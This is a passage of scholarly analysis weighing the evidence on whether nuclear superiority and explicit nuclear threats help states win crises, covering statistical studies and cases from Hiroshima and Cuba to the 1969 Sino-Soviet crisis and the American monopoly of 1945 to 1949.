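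Better arithmetic cannot reliably separate the effect of nuclear superiority from that of conventional superiority, because the state with more warheads also had the stronger conventional forces in all but two of the pairs, which concern Angola and Afghanistan. Conventional superiority and type of government together predict nuclear superiority perfectly. No democracy in the record was conventionally stronger than its opponent but had fewer nuclear weapons, so the outcome for such a state has to be extrapolated, and the result depends on the form of the regression model. When Higgins and colleagues recorded conventional superiority as a simple yes or no instead of a share of power, the p-value for nuclear superiority rose to 0.383.

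Conventional forces offer a rival explanation for who wins crises. Kroenig reports that a conventional advantage helps states in general but makes no difference among nuclear-armed ones. But the 2025 article *Threading the Needle* presents a theory in which nuclear states can coerce each other by threatening limited conventional success, and nuclear superiority plays only a small part. Such coercion should be rare, because the challenger has to win without provoking nuclear use. The same side usually had both advantages in the twenty crises, so we cannot tell from them which advantage mattered.

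Assured second-strike capability held up better as a predictor. Across the models that Higgins and colleagues tried, states that had it were consistently more likely to win crises. The effect was significant at the 5 percent level in all but two models, where it came close. They explain this with a variation of Kroenig's theory, in which a state whose weapons might not survive an attack has more to fear from escalation, but once its weapons are safe, extra warheads on either side make little difference to its resolve.

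This explanation is sensible and fits Schelling's view of second-strike forces. But the finding comes from the same small set of crises and is open to the same doubts. Higgins and colleagues acknowledge this and urge extreme caution about any conclusion from these data, including their own. Kroenig thinks some questions are important enough to deserve the best available answer, even if it can't be perfect. That is fair, but the best available answer here may be that superiority was associated with winning and that nobody can tell why.

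### Very unequal arsenals

If a larger arsenal helps, a much larger one should help more. Abby Fanlo and Lauren Sukin tested this in a study that Sukin summarises in the Carnegie Endowment's *When Nuclear Superiority Isn't Superior* (2023). Using ICB data up to 2010, they tried every possible definition of superiority, starting with a single extra warhead. For each definition, they excluded crises in which the arsenals were too similar to qualify and compared how often the states with larger and smaller arsenals won.

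With the loosest definition, they found, like Kroenig, that superiority had a positive and significant effect. The advantage disappeared when they required the larger arsenal to be at least twice the size of the smaller one. As the gap widened further, superiority was associated with failure. In crises where one side had at least 18 times as many warheads, the weaker side deterred its opponent 82 percent of the time. Where the ratio was at least 50 to one, the superior state failed in every crisis except, arguably, one involving France in 1961.

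This is a serious problem for Kroenig's theory. His model is most believable when one side would suffer far more than the other, but superior states did worst in those crises. Fanlo and Sukin coded the cases in six ways, including one that reproduced Kroenig's changes to the coding of the Korean War and the 1969 border conflict. Large advantages did not help under any of the six codings.

Their explanation is that weaker states show more resolve, often because their survival is at stake. This is the second row of the table, where the inferior state's higher stakes cancel the other side's advantage. The formula therefore fits their results only if stakes usually matter more than arsenal size when one side has far more warheads.

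Their figures are weaker than they look, however. Each stricter definition leaves fewer crises, and a rate of 82 percent could come from as few as nine cases in eleven. A state with a very small arsenal is also likely to be a regional power defending something close to home against a distant superpower, so it may win because of where the dispute is rather than the size of the arsenals. Sukin suggests that an American nuclear build-up could backfire, but the evidence supports the more modest claim that it would probably not help against a much weaker nuclear state such as North Korea.

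Preble and Ruiz reject this use of history. They argue that every crisis is unique, and that treating crises as interchangeable data points leaves out the personalities and accidents that decided them. They prefer to ask what leaders thought at the time, and cite President Kennedy's later remark that even the missiles in Cuba would have been "a substantial deterrent to me".

Leaders' own words are useful evidence of whether larger arsenals made them feel stronger, which a count of victories cannot show. But four case studies cannot establish that superiority never helps, particularly if each crisis is as unique as Preble and Ruiz say. Preble and Ruiz also support their position with Sechser and Fuhrmann's success rates and Sukin's results, both of which come from the kind of counting they object to in Kroenig's work.

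### How the two sets of results can both hold

Kroenig argued that a new measure should agree with established measures of the same thing, and that the MCT data failed this test because almost nothing in them except a show of force predicted success. In the comments below his post, he added that the challenger's nuclear weapons had a significant negative effect in ten of 29 models in Sechser and Fuhrmann's online appendix. He did not find it credible that nuclear weapons could be a liability. But the ICB and MCT data measure different things, so there is no reason to expect their results to agree.

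| Study | Cases | Success | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beardsley and Asal | Crises, 1945–2000 | The state gains concessions or its opponent backs down | Nuclear states facing non-nuclear ones, against other pairs |
| Kroenig | 20 crises between nuclear states | The state achieves its basic goals | Larger arsenals against smaller ones |
| Sechser and Fuhrmann | Compellent threats, 1918–2001 | The target meets every demand without being forced | Nuclear challengers against non-nuclear ones |

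Suppose A and B both have nuclear weapons, but A has more and holds a border valley. B demands the valley, A refuses, and B drops the matter. Kroenig would record a victory for the superior state, while Sechser and Fuhrmann would record a failed threat by a nuclear challenger. Ten such cases would give superior states a perfect record in the first study and nuclear challengers a record of complete failure in the second, and both studies would be accurate. If nuclear weapons help states resist demands, they will tend to look effective in crisis data and ineffective in threat data.

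The same crisis can count as a win or a loss depending on how success is defined. In the Berlin Wall crisis, the Soviet Union demanded that the United States and its allies leave West Berlin. They stayed, but the Soviet Union divided the city, and the ICB data list the crisis as a Soviet victory. Sechser and Fuhrmann's book counts a demand as a failure if the target refuses it.

The studies also use different comparison groups. Sechser and Fuhrmann ask whether a state does better with nuclear weapons than without them, while Kroenig looks only at nuclear states and asks whether the better-armed side wins. The MCT data contain too few threats between nuclear states to answer Kroenig's question.

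Beardsley and Asal's findings are harder to reconcile with the MCT results, because both concern nuclear states facing non-nuclear ones. Part of the difference may come from crises in which the nuclear state was resisting a demand, and part from crises it won by fighting. To separate these cases, researchers would have to record, for each crisis Beardsley and Asal counted as a win, what the nuclear state wanted, whether it made a threat, and whether its opponent gave in before or after fighting began.

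## Explicit nuclear threats since 1945

Most of the threats and crises counted so far involved no nuclear threat. Downes and Glaser looked for nuclear signals in the 50 compellent threats by nuclear-armed challengers and found them in only six. By their definition, 6 percent of the cases in Beardsley and Asal's crisis data and 17 percent of those in Kroenig's contain a nuclear compellent threat. Downes and Glaser therefore collected the cases in which a state made a demand and threatened to use a nuclear weapon if the target refused. The counts below come from their 2024 working paper. Security Studies published the final version, *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, in 2026.

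Scholars disagree about how much these few cases matter. In the discussion with Trager and colleagues, Reiter called the record of nuclear coercion very limited. Sechser and Fuhrmann replied that they had examined almost the entire nuclear age and knew of no theory in which nuclear coercion works only when the threat is explicit. That is a good answer to the view, which Nitze held, that the bomb affects every dispute. But a government deciding whether to make a nuclear threat learns little from cases like the American ultimatum to Haiti, so it has to rely on the few explicit threats.

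### What counts as a nuclear threat

A nuclear compellent threat combines a demand that the target change the status quo with a threat to use a nuclear weapon if it does not. Either part can be implicit. The target may already know the demand from earlier negotiations, and the threat may consist of an alert, bombers kept in the air, or warheads fitted to missiles. Even threats made in words tend to be indirect. During the Suez crisis of 1956, the Soviet leader Nikolai Bulganin asked the British prime minister what situation Britain would be in if stronger states attacked it with "rocket weapons".

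Downes and Glaser list twenty well-known cases that they leave out. In eleven, the threat was meant to deter, as when the United States protected Taiwan in 1954 and 1958. In four, they find a demand but no nuclear threat. These include the Falklands War, the 1991 Gulf War and the negotiations that ended the Korean War, although President Eisenhower later claimed that nuclear threats had brought China to terms. In three more, there was no clear demand. For example, President Truman said in November 1950 that the United States was considering using nuclear weapons in Korea, then hastily retracted the remark.

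The last two exclusions are Israel's nuclear signals in 1973 and Pakistan's in 1990. Both states were trying to draw the United States into a crisis, and their enemies may not have known about the signals. Leaving them out makes sense in a study of how adversaries respond, but it removes the Israeli case that Reiter considered a possible success.

### Ten threats in nine crises

The remaining list has ten threats, because the Soviet Union made two against China in 1969.

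| Year | Challenger and target | Demand | Nuclear threat | Path | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | United States, Japan | Surrender unconditionally | Truman warns of more atomic attacks after Hiroshima | Surprise | Yes |
| 1956 | Soviet Union, Britain and France | Withdraw from the Suez Canal area | Letters hint at rocket attacks | Surprise | No |
| 1958 | Soviet Union, Britain, France and United States | Withdraw from West Berlin | Nuclear tests; missiles sent to East Germany | Selection | No |
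| 1961 | Soviet Union, Britain, France and United States | Withdraw from West Berlin | About fifty nuclear tests | Selection | No |
| 1962 | United States, Soviet Union | Remove missiles from Cuba | Nuclear alert at the second-highest level | Both | Yes |
| June 1969 | Soviet Union, China | Return to border talks | Bombers practise attacks on models of Chinese nuclear sites | Selection | No |
| August 1969 | Soviet Union, China | Return to border talks | Diplomats ask other governments about a strike on Chinese nuclear sites | Selection | Yes |
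| October 1969 | United States, Soviet Union and North Vietnam | End the Vietnam War | Worldwide nuclear alert | Selection | No |
| 1973 | United States, Egypt | Withdraw a request for American and Soviet troops | Note warns of two nuclear powers clashing in Egypt | Surprise | No |
| 2001–02 | India, Pakistan | Stop supporting terrorists and hand over twenty suspects | Missile movements and a missile test | Selection | No |

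Three of the ten threats succeeded. That 30 percent rate is close to the 32 percent that Sechser and Fuhrmann report for non-nuclear challengers, but with so few cases the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 11 to 60 percent, so explicit nuclear threats could be much more or much less effective than ordinary ones. Downes and Glaser say that two of the failures, the American alert of 1969 and the warning to Egypt, barely qualify as nuclear threats. Excluding them would raise the rate to 38 percent.

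Governments also choose when to make nuclear threats. If they avoid threatening opponents who seem determined to resist, the recorded cases will make such threats look more effective than they are. Downes and Glaser accept that this may bias their list but think it does little harm to their study, because they want to know when nuclear threats work and make no claim about how likely the next one is to succeed.

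### Two paths to a nuclear threat

Downes and Glaser expect the credibility of a nuclear threat to depend on six factors: the nuclear balance, how badly retaliation could hurt the challenger, how much the challenger has at stake, whether it has more at stake than the target, how far norms against nuclear use restrain it, and whether conventional forces could do the job. Most of these resemble Sechser and Fuhrmann's conditions. Downes and Glaser add that, depending on how the crisis began, these factors may be of little use in predicting its outcome.

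On the selection path, the target knows from the start that the dispute could become nuclear. Less committed governments drop out early, as in Fearon's argument, so the nuclear balance no longer predicts the winner and the outcome depends on what each side does during the crisis.

On the surprise path, the target did not know the challenger had nuclear weapons, or did not think they were relevant to the dispute. Suppose B moves troops into the border valley, believing A can respond only with its army, and A then reveals a bomb. B had accepted the risk of losing a battle but had never considered the risk of losing a city. If B cannot retaliate, it has a strong new reason to leave. If B's arsenal is as large as A's, the threat does not change what each could do to the other, but B may still learn from it that A cares more about the valley than B had thought.

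A nuclear advantage should therefore help the challenger on the surprise path and make little difference on the selection path. The record fits this pattern, since two of the four surprise threats succeeded and only one of the six selection threats did, but there are far too few cases to confirm the theory. The classification also requires judgment. Both failed surprise threats came from states that had stayed out of the crisis. Downes and Glaser argue that the target then had to weigh all six factors afresh, so that a weak interest could outweigh a surprise. This is reasonable, but it also makes the theory compatible with both the success and the failure of surprise threats.

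### Japan, 1945

The American threat to Japan in 1945 is the clearest case of a nuclear threat that came as a surprise. On July 26 the United States and Britain demanded unconditional surrender and threatened "prompt and utter destruction", without saying how. Japanese leaders could reasonably have expected more conventional firebombing. On August 6 an atomic bomb killed at least 70,000 people in Hiroshima in the initial blast, and Truman warned Japan to expect "a rain of ruin from the air" if it did not accept the American terms. Downes and Glaser date the nuclear threat from that statement, since no one in Tokyo could have feared an atomic bomb before then.

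On August 9 a second bomb killed another 35,000 people in Nagasaki. On the same day the Soviet Union invaded Japanese-held Manchuria. The Japanese government accepted the Allied terms on August 15.

Historians still disagree about which of these events mattered most. The historian Tsuyoshi Hasegawa reports that by the day after Hiroshima most of the cabinet knew that further atomic attacks might follow if Japan did not surrender. Yet the cabinet stayed divided until Emperor Hirohito intervened. He had no formal power to impose his decision, and the ministers obeyed out of deference. Downes and Glaser think it may be impossible to say whether the bombs or the Soviet attack influenced him more, but they conclude that the bombs played at least a significant role. They note that Hasegawa disagrees.

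A firmer conclusion is difficult because only three days separated Hiroshima from the Soviet invasion, which leaves little evidence of what the bombs would have achieved on their own. Japan's remaining hope was that the prospect of losses in an invasion would persuade the United States to offer better terms. More atomic bombs would have weakened that hope by giving the United States a way to destroy Japan without invading. A Soviet attack would also have weakened it by adding a powerful enemy to a war Japan was already losing.

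Even if the bombs did cause Japan's surrender, the case is a poor guide to later nuclear threats. Japan could not retaliate, and there was not yet a taboo or tradition against using nuclear weapons. Above all, the United States had just destroyed a city, so its threat to use the bomb again was plainly credible. States making later nuclear threats have had to make them credible without using the weapon first.

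### Cuba, 1962

According to Downes and Glaser, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev expected to have nuclear missiles in Cuba ready to fire before the United States noticed. He therefore did not think he was starting a nuclear crisis, which is why they treat the American reaction as partly a surprise. Kennedy publicly demanded the removal of all offensive weapons from the island. The United States blockaded Cuba, prepared to attack it, and raised its forces' alert level on October 22 and again on October 24.

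The second alert is the nuclear threat in the table, but it probably did not cause Khrushchev to withdraw the missiles. The historians Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali found that by the morning of October 25 he was convinced that he could not keep them in Cuba without a war. News of the alert had not reached Moscow in time to influence him. He feared an American invasion, which he thought would inevitably lead to a nuclear exchange.

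The American alert may have influenced Khrushchev's terms. When he heard of it, he offered to remove the Soviet missiles from Cuba in return for a promise not to invade the island. When no attack came, he decided he could ask for more and demanded that the United States also remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey. Kennedy publicly promised not to invade and privately agreed to remove the Jupiters.

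This sequence supports Schelling's idea that danger can coerce without a deliberate nuclear threat. But the danger influenced both leaders. The United States had far more nuclear weapons and much stronger conventional forces in the area, yet Kennedy believed that an attack on Cuba would lead to a nuclear war whose damage to his own country would far exceed anything at stake. Downes and Glaser count the crisis as an American success but say that, in a sense, each leader compelled the other.

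It is not obvious which side was the challenger in the Cuban missile crisis. In the discussion with Trager and colleagues, Beardsley pointed out that if the story begins before the missiles arrived in Cuba, the Soviet Union looks like the challenger. On that reading, it coerced the United States into withdrawing its Jupiter missiles and giving assurances about Fidel Castro's government. Reiter starts from the same point but sees the Americans as restoring a nuclear-free Cuba.

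Under Sechser's rule about material change, the American demand was compellent because the Soviet missiles were already in Cuba, and the Soviet demand would be compellent too because the Jupiters were already in Turkey. If the Soviet demand also counted as backed by a nuclear threat, Downes and Glaser's list would have four successes in eleven, one of them by the side with the smaller arsenal. The best-known success of nuclear compellence ended in a bargain, though this does not show that the two sides did equally well, since Khrushchev had to retreat in public while Kennedy's concession on Turkey stayed secret.

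### The Soviet threats to China, 1969

On March 2, 1969, Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet patrol on Zhenbao, a disputed island in the Ussuri River, and killed about thirty soldiers. A larger clash followed on March 15. Mao Zedong apparently wanted only to discourage Soviet provocations on the border, and ordered his forces to stop after the second battle. Soviet leaders did not know this and feared a mass attack by the Chinese army, which had about twice as many divisions near the border as theirs.

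The Soviet Union first tried to deter China, and a military newspaper threatened it with "crushing nuclear retaliation". When China ignored proposals to resume border talks, the Soviet government began using nuclear signals to get it to negotiate. In June, nuclear-capable bombers in the Soviet Far East practised attacks on models of Chinese nuclear facilities. China still refused to talk, and in late July Mao rejected a proposal for a high-level meeting.

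In mid-August, Soviet diplomats began asking foreign communist parties, East European allies and the United States how they would react to a strike on China's nuclear facilities. Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, told reporters about the inquiries on August 27. That day the Chinese Communist Party ordered preparations for a mass evacuation of the big cities and urged residents to dig shelters. The next day it ordered a general mobilisation in the border regions. Mao said that a single bomb could kill all the party's leaders if they met in Beijing.

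China moved towards the Soviet position in stages. On September 11 the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, met his Soviet counterpart, Aleksei Kosygin, at Beijing airport. They agreed on measures to calm the border, but China still insisted that the Soviet Union first admit that the existing border rested on "unequal" treaties. Further signs of an attack followed, including an article in a London newspaper by a Soviet journalist whom the CIA considered an agent. Chinese leaders expected a strike on October 1, their national day. When no strike came, they agreed on October 7 to talks without conditions.

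The 1969 Sino-Soviet border crisis is the best evidence that a nuclear threat can compel. China made a concession and also planned to evacuate its largest cities, which a government would not do if it thought the threat was a bluff. The same nuclear balance had produced no concession in June, which fits Downes and Glaser's claim that superiority alone did not decide the crisis. In their view, the August inquiries worked because they showed Mao that the Soviet Union cared far more about the border than he had supposed.

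However, the case fits the selection path less neatly than they suggest. By their own account, Mao probably did not consider Soviet nuclear weapons when he ordered the March attack, because he thought the dispute was too small. That sounds like the start of a surprise case. They would answer that he then had months of nuclear signals and chose to stay in the crisis. This is fair, but it shows that a crisis can begin on one path and end on the other.

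Sechser and Fuhrmann accept that the Soviet Union made a credible nuclear threat against China in 1969, but they call the result a "feeble" success at best, because China conceded nothing once the talks began and the Soviet Union made most of the concessions. Downes and Glaser reply that the Soviet Union had demanded only that China negotiate, and that it stopped making nuclear threats in October, so China's refusal to concede anything in the talks does not mean the threat failed. They are right about this, but Sechser and Fuhrmann are also right that the threat won very little.

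The threat may have worked partly because it won so little. In the earlier example of the border valley, B should give up land worth 20 once the chance of attack exceeds about 9 percent. If B were giving up something worth only 1, the threshold would be about half a percent. China lost some pride by agreeing to talks but gave up no land, so even a slight chance of a nuclear strike could have justified agreeing. The case is therefore weak evidence that a nuclear threat could force a state to hand over territory.

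In a rival explanation, the political scientist Hyun-Binn Cho argues that China heard through Romanian diplomats that President Nixon wanted better relations, and that this strengthened advice to Chinese leaders that talks with Moscow would bring Washington closer. Downes and Glaser object that Cho has no direct evidence from Mao or his inner circle, and that the Chinese notes of the key meeting with the Romanians do not mention the message. Cho agrees that the August threat had an immediate effect in Beijing. The American opening may have made talks more attractive, but it does not explain the evacuations.

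### Why the other threats failed

The Soviet Union undermined its own threats over Berlin. In 1958 and 1961 it demanded that the Western powers leave West Berlin, and backed the demand with nuclear tests and, in 1958, with nuclear missiles stationed in East Germany. But Khrushchev repeatedly extended his deadlines and finally cancelled them, and he never signed the separate treaty with East Germany that would have dared the United States to try to reach the city. American officials concluded that the threat was not credible and stood firm. The United States also had a vast nuclear advantage, so it's hard to tell how much Khrushchev's retreats mattered.

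India was similarly inconsistent after terrorists attacked its parliament in December 2001. It sent 800,000 troops to the Pakistani border, moved nuclear-capable missiles into northern Punjab and test-fired another. But its officials threatened nuclear retaliation only if Pakistan used nuclear weapons first. The troops stayed on the border for months while Pakistan deployed its own. Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, made some superficial concessions and soon went back on them.

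Whether Berlin and India belong on the list is debatable, since the spoken nuclear threats in both cases were deterrent. Downes and Glaser include them because the challengers also took visible steps with their nuclear forces to support a compellent demand. They add that even a state that promises not to strike first can use the danger of nuclear war to win concessions, by creating a situation in which its opponent might strike first. This is a good reason for including them, although a test or a missile movement is weaker evidence of a state's intentions than an explicit threat.

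Nixon's nuclear alert of October 1969 failed because Soviet leaders could not tell what it was for. He had written privately to the North Vietnamese leader Ho Chi Minh, threatening measures of "great consequence and force" unless there was a breakthrough by November 1. When Ho rebuffed him, Nixon ordered the alert, hoping it would make the Soviet Union press its ally to settle. For more than two weeks, American forces cut back training flights and flew nuclear-armed bombers in circles over the polar ice cap. Nixon wanted Soviet intelligence to notice but not the American public, so he kept the alert small, which could make it look like a bluff.

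No one told the Soviet government what it was supposed to do. The alert also began in the week after China agreed to border talks, and Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger apparently did not consider that Moscow might take it as a warning about China. The case is very weak evidence of whether a clear nuclear threat would have worked.

The American note to Egypt during the 1973 war was vaguer still. President Anwar Sadat had asked the United States and the Soviet Union to send troops to enforce a ceasefire with Israel. Nixon refused, and asked him to consider what would happen to Egypt if two nuclear powers confronted each other there. Egypt complied, but Downes and Glaser doubt that the nuclear warning was the reason, since so many other decisions would have had to come before any nuclear attack. A Soviet official later recalled, at second hand, that Sadat dismissed the American nuclear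 alert during the crisis as "cheap blackmail".

### How coding decides the count

With so few cases, classifying one differently can change the result. The Soviet threat over Suez is a success in the MCT data and a failure in Downes and Glaser's list, although the two sources agree on the events. Britain and France received Bulganin's letters on November 5, 1956, and then stopped their attack on Egypt.

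Downes and Glaser count the Soviet threat as a failure because the letters very likely did not cause the retreat. The Soviet Union had been busy crushing the uprising in Hungary and had far less at stake in Egypt than the attackers. It also could not deliver nuclear weapons to the countries it threatened. Histories that draw on Soviet records confirm that it was bluffing. The British cabinet was not very worried, and scholars almost unanimously credit American economic pressure with ending the operation.

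The MCT data are supposed to treat such cases the same way. Sechser says that a target's compliance does not count if it acted for reasons other than the threat, as with the hostages in Iran. His article nevertheless counts the Soviet threat to France as a success for a nuclear state, and *Standoffs* counts the threats to both France and Britain as successes. Sechser's rule, applied strictly, would probably make both failures, which would lower the success rate for nuclear challengers in the chapter's lists from 20 to 16 percent. Counting Suez as a success in Downes and Glaser's list would raise their rate from 30 to 40 percent.

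The success rate is lower when counted by target than by threat, because the failed demands over Berlin each went to three governments. The ten threats had sixteen targets, counting China once for each threat it received, and three of the sixteen (19 percent) gave way.

Stricter definitions could eliminate every success. The MCT data exclude Japan because the threat came during a war. If the missile trade makes Cuba a draw, and the talks that followed make China a failure, none of the nine threats on the list succeeded. Readers need not accept all three judgments, and the one about China seems wrong for the reason Downes and Glaser give. But whether the success rate is zero or 40 percent depends on definitions that reasonable scholars dispute, so the individual cases are better evidence than the rate.

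### Threats after 2002

Downes and Glaser find no compellent nuclear threats after the crisis between India and Pakistan. They classify North Korea's later nuclear threats against the United States, in 2013, 2016 and 2017, as deterrent, along with the American threats against North Korea in 2017.

North Korea's main message is better read as deterrence than as coercion. In 2016 its leader, Kim Jong Un, said the country would use nuclear weapons first only if hostile forces used theirs to invade it. Its enemies could comply by not attacking. In their discussion with Trager and colleagues, Sechser and Fuhrmann cite Kim's statement against American officials who described his intentions as coercive.

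Some North Korean statements are harder to classify. Reiter quotes a December 2017 report in North Korean state media, which warned that continual American and South Korean military exercises could cause a nuclear war "any moment". He takes this as a sign that North Korea might use nuclear threats to end the exercises. A threat with that aim would be compellent, because stopping exercises already under way would be a material change. But Downes and Glaser's definition of a nuclear compellent threat requires an explicit or implied threat to use nuclear weapons, and the warning did not say that North Korea would use one if the exercises continued.

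President Trump claimed the opposite, that his firmness had brought North Korea to talks with the South in early 2018. If he had demanded those talks under a nuclear threat, the case would resemble the Soviet pressure on China. Downes and Glaser's classification implies that the American threats aimed to prevent an attack, so the talks would not count as successful nuclear compellence even if the threats helped cause them.

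Counting every statement that mentions nuclear weapons would give a very different picture. According to Perkovich's *How to Assess Nuclear 'Threats' in the Twenty-First Century* (2026), researchers at a German institute compiled a 257-page index of Russian nuclear-related statements and international responses, and it covers only the period up to June 2023. Most statements about nuclear weapons do not tell a particular government what to do or what will happen if it refuses, and without both there is no demand whose success can be measured.

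## The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

Downes and Glaser's list of nuclear threats has no entries between Japan in 1945 and Suez in 1956, a gap that includes the entire American nuclear monopoly. In a talk at the Carnegie Council (2010), the historian Michael Gordin dated the monopoly from the destruction of Hiroshima on August 6, 1945, to the first Soviet test on August 29, 1949. No state has had such a lead since. If a nuclear lead lets a state impose its will on a rival, the evidence should appear in these four years.

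### Bombs, bombers and war plans

The table gives the official size of the American arsenal, from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*. It also gives a higher count from Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, a table in a reference work on American statistics. The official figures are probably more accurate, because the department drew them from the government's own records.

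| Year | Official stockpile | Combined yield (megatons) | Gartner's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 | 235 |

On either count, the arsenal was tiny by later standards. The stockpile peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967 (Norris 2013, *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*). Most of the growth during the monopoly came near its end. Norris, Cochran and Arkin date the first mass-produced bomb to March 1949, five months before the Soviet test.

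The United States had limited means of delivering its atomic bombs. The political scientist Paul Avey reports in *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, a chapter of his 2019 book on non-nuclear states that confront nuclear ones, that only 30 to 35 American bombers could carry an atomic bomb from 1946 to mid-1948. They all belonged to one unit in New Mexico and needed bases abroad to reach Soviet targets. Weapons and Warfare, a popular military history site, puts the number of such bombers at 60 by late 1948.

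In 1948 a crew of 39 needed nearly two days to assemble one weapon. The assembly teams could ready only two bombs a day, so preparing all fifty would have taken about 25 days. When General Curtis LeMay took over Strategic Air Command, the bomber force, late that year, he ordered a simulated attack, and no crew hit its target. Crews typically missed by almost two miles, too far for a Hiroshima-type bomb to destroy its target.

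Military planners knew they had too few bombs. In September 1945, when there was material for one or two, they asked for at least 123 and ideally 466 (Nuclear Secrecy Blog, 2012). The most careful estimate of what an attack would achieve came in May 1949, in a secret report to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services. In *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*, Harmon, Rice and colleagues (1949) estimated that a planned attack on seventy Soviet cities over about thirty days would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent and kill as many as 2.7 million people.

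But they did not expect the Soviet government to surrender. They thought the bombing would make most Soviet people more willing to fight and would not seriously slow the army's first advances into Western Europe and the Middle East. Even this estimate assumed that every bomb in the plan would reach its target.

In March 1949 the British estimated that the West could muster about ten divisions against a Soviet attack in Europe. The Soviet Union had 30 to 35 in Eastern Europe and another 135 to 140 at home. According to an American policy paper of November 1948, Soviet forces could overrun the continent in about six months. American planners expected to retreat, bomb the Soviet Union from a distance and then fight their way back, much as in the Second World War. Both sides could therefore do great harm, and the Soviet Union could do it to America's allies without nuclear weapons.

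### Eastern Europe, Iran and Czechoslovakia

American diplomats hoped the bomb would give them influence over Eastern Europe. At the London foreign ministers' meeting in September 1945, Secretary of State Byrnes sought more representative governments in Romania and Bulgaria, but his Soviet counterpart, Vyacheslav Molotov, took a hard line. Holloway, in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*, explains this as a deliberate policy based on Stalin's fear that any sign of weakness would invite more pressure.

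According to Holloway, Truman never explicitly threatened the Soviet Union with nuclear weapons, although both governments were aware of them in the background. That awareness did not loosen Soviet control of Eastern Europe. The Soviet army already occupied much of the region, so the United States would have had to make Stalin give up something he held and valued highly, which is the kind of demand skeptics expect to fail.

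Stalin gave way more easily in places his army did not hold. In August 1945 he asked for an occupation zone in Japan, and Truman refused. Within two weeks the Soviet military forbade its ships and planes to go to the northern island of Hokkaido. In 1946 the Soviet Union pressed Turkey for control of the straits between the Black Sea and the Mediterranean, then dropped the demand when Turkey refused with American and British support. Stalin also restrained the French and Italian Communists until 1947.

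In Iran, Soviet troops stayed past the agreed withdrawal date of March 2, 1946. Iran sought American support and complained to the new United Nations, and the troops had left by May. Truman later claimed to have sent Stalin an ultimatum, but historians have found no record of one. Iran had also agreed to an oil deal, which gave Stalin another reason to leave. When Iran went back on that deal, he did not send the troops in again, which is better evidence of caution than the withdrawal itself. The bomb may have contributed to that caution, but so may the wish to avoid any war with the United States and Britain.

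The monopoly did not prevent the Communist takeover of Czechoslovakia in February 1948. The Czechoslovak Communist Party already controlled the police, and it seized full power after a group of non-Communist ministers resigned in protest. The United States, Britain and France condemned the takeover, but none of them invoked the bomb. It's hard to see what the United States could have demanded with a nuclear threat, because Soviet troops had left the country in 1945 and Czechoslovaks carried out the takeover themselves. The takeover was a failure of American influence, but it is weak evidence about whether nuclear coercion works.

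### The Berlin blockade

Berlin lay deep inside the Soviet occupation zone of Germany, but American, British and French forces held its western sectors. In June 1948 the three Western powers agreed to create a West German state, and General Lucius Clay, the American military governor, announced a new currency for the western zones. The Soviet Union closed the roads to Berlin on June 19, and the railways and waterways five days later. Stalin hoped to make the Western powers reopen negotiations about Germany as a whole or abandon the city.

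The timing is puzzling, because the Soviet Union would have its own bomb just over a year later. Avey argues that Stalin thought waiting would be worse, since a West German state tied to the United States would be a lasting threat. Molotov said that losing in Germany would mean having lost the last war. As in Kroenig's formula, high stakes could outweigh an inferior position.

The United States supplied Berlin by air, and on July 15 announced that it would send sixty B-29 bombers to Britain. Holloway calls this the most overt use of the bomb in support of American foreign policy in these years. Avey calls it a weak signal, because the aircraft could not carry atomic bombs and the Soviet government was probably aware of that. Both descriptions can be right, because there were so few nuclear signals in this period that even a weak one could be the most overt.

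The bombers probably did not change Soviet policy. The Soviet leadership had approved new air defences, mainly around Moscow, on June 30, two weeks before the announcement. Soviet leaders already expected the United States to use atomic bombs if the crisis became a war, so they learned little from the deployment.

The Soviet Union was careful from the start of the Berlin blockade. It did not shoot at the transport planes or jam their radar, and its officials continued to help manage the air routes into the city. Food and coal still reached the western sectors from the Soviet zone, and in October 1948 an American intelligence office reported that this trade met most of the sectors' needs. Stalin could have tightened the blockade but ended it in May 1949. In return he received only a new meeting of foreign ministers, and the Western powers went ahead with creating a West German state.

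In the Berlin blockade, the Soviet Union, which did not yet have nuclear weapons, tried and failed to force the nuclear-armed United States to give ground. Downes and Glaser classify the American side of the crisis as deterrence, which fits the view that nuclear weapons help states keep what they have. However, Avey acknowledges that little direct evidence shows Soviet leaders weighing an American nuclear response in their decisions about Berlin. Trade with the western sectors also had economic motives, and the Soviet authorities could not have sealed the city completely.

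### The case for an ultimatum

Some people in the West wanted the United States to use its advantage before the Soviet Union caught up. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the wartime bomb project, wrote in January 1946 that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy the capacity of any untrustworthy state that began to build atomic weapons. That October, the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the Soviet Union be pressed to accept an international authority over nuclear weapons, even at the risk of war, and predicted that it would agree. Winston Churchill, then out of office, told the American ambassador in London in April 1948 that the West should threaten to raze Soviet cities unless the Soviet Union left Berlin and eastern Germany.

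Some Americans argued for confronting the Soviet Union while only the United States had the bomb. They reasoned that the threat would lose its force once the Soviet Union could retaliate, and that a war in the 1940s would be terrible but a war between two nuclear states would be worse. Soviet officials knew of such talk. In September 1946 their ambassador in Washington reported that some Americans were openly calling for war with the atomic bomb. In June 1948 the embassy protested about remarks in *Newsweek* on destroying Soviet cities by General George Kenney, then head of Strategic Air Command.

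Truman's government did not adopt the idea of preventive war. The war plan that Harmon's committee examined assumed that Soviet aggression had started the war. Few senior officials thought the Soviet Union would start a war deliberately, so they had less reason to strike first. The strategy paper NSC 68 gave the fullest official rejection in April 1950, after the monopoly had ended. It argued that an atomic attack would not make the Soviet government surrender, that Soviet forces could still dominate most of Eurasia, and that Americans would find an unprovoked attack unacceptable. Truman said publicly that September that preventive war was a weapon of dictators.

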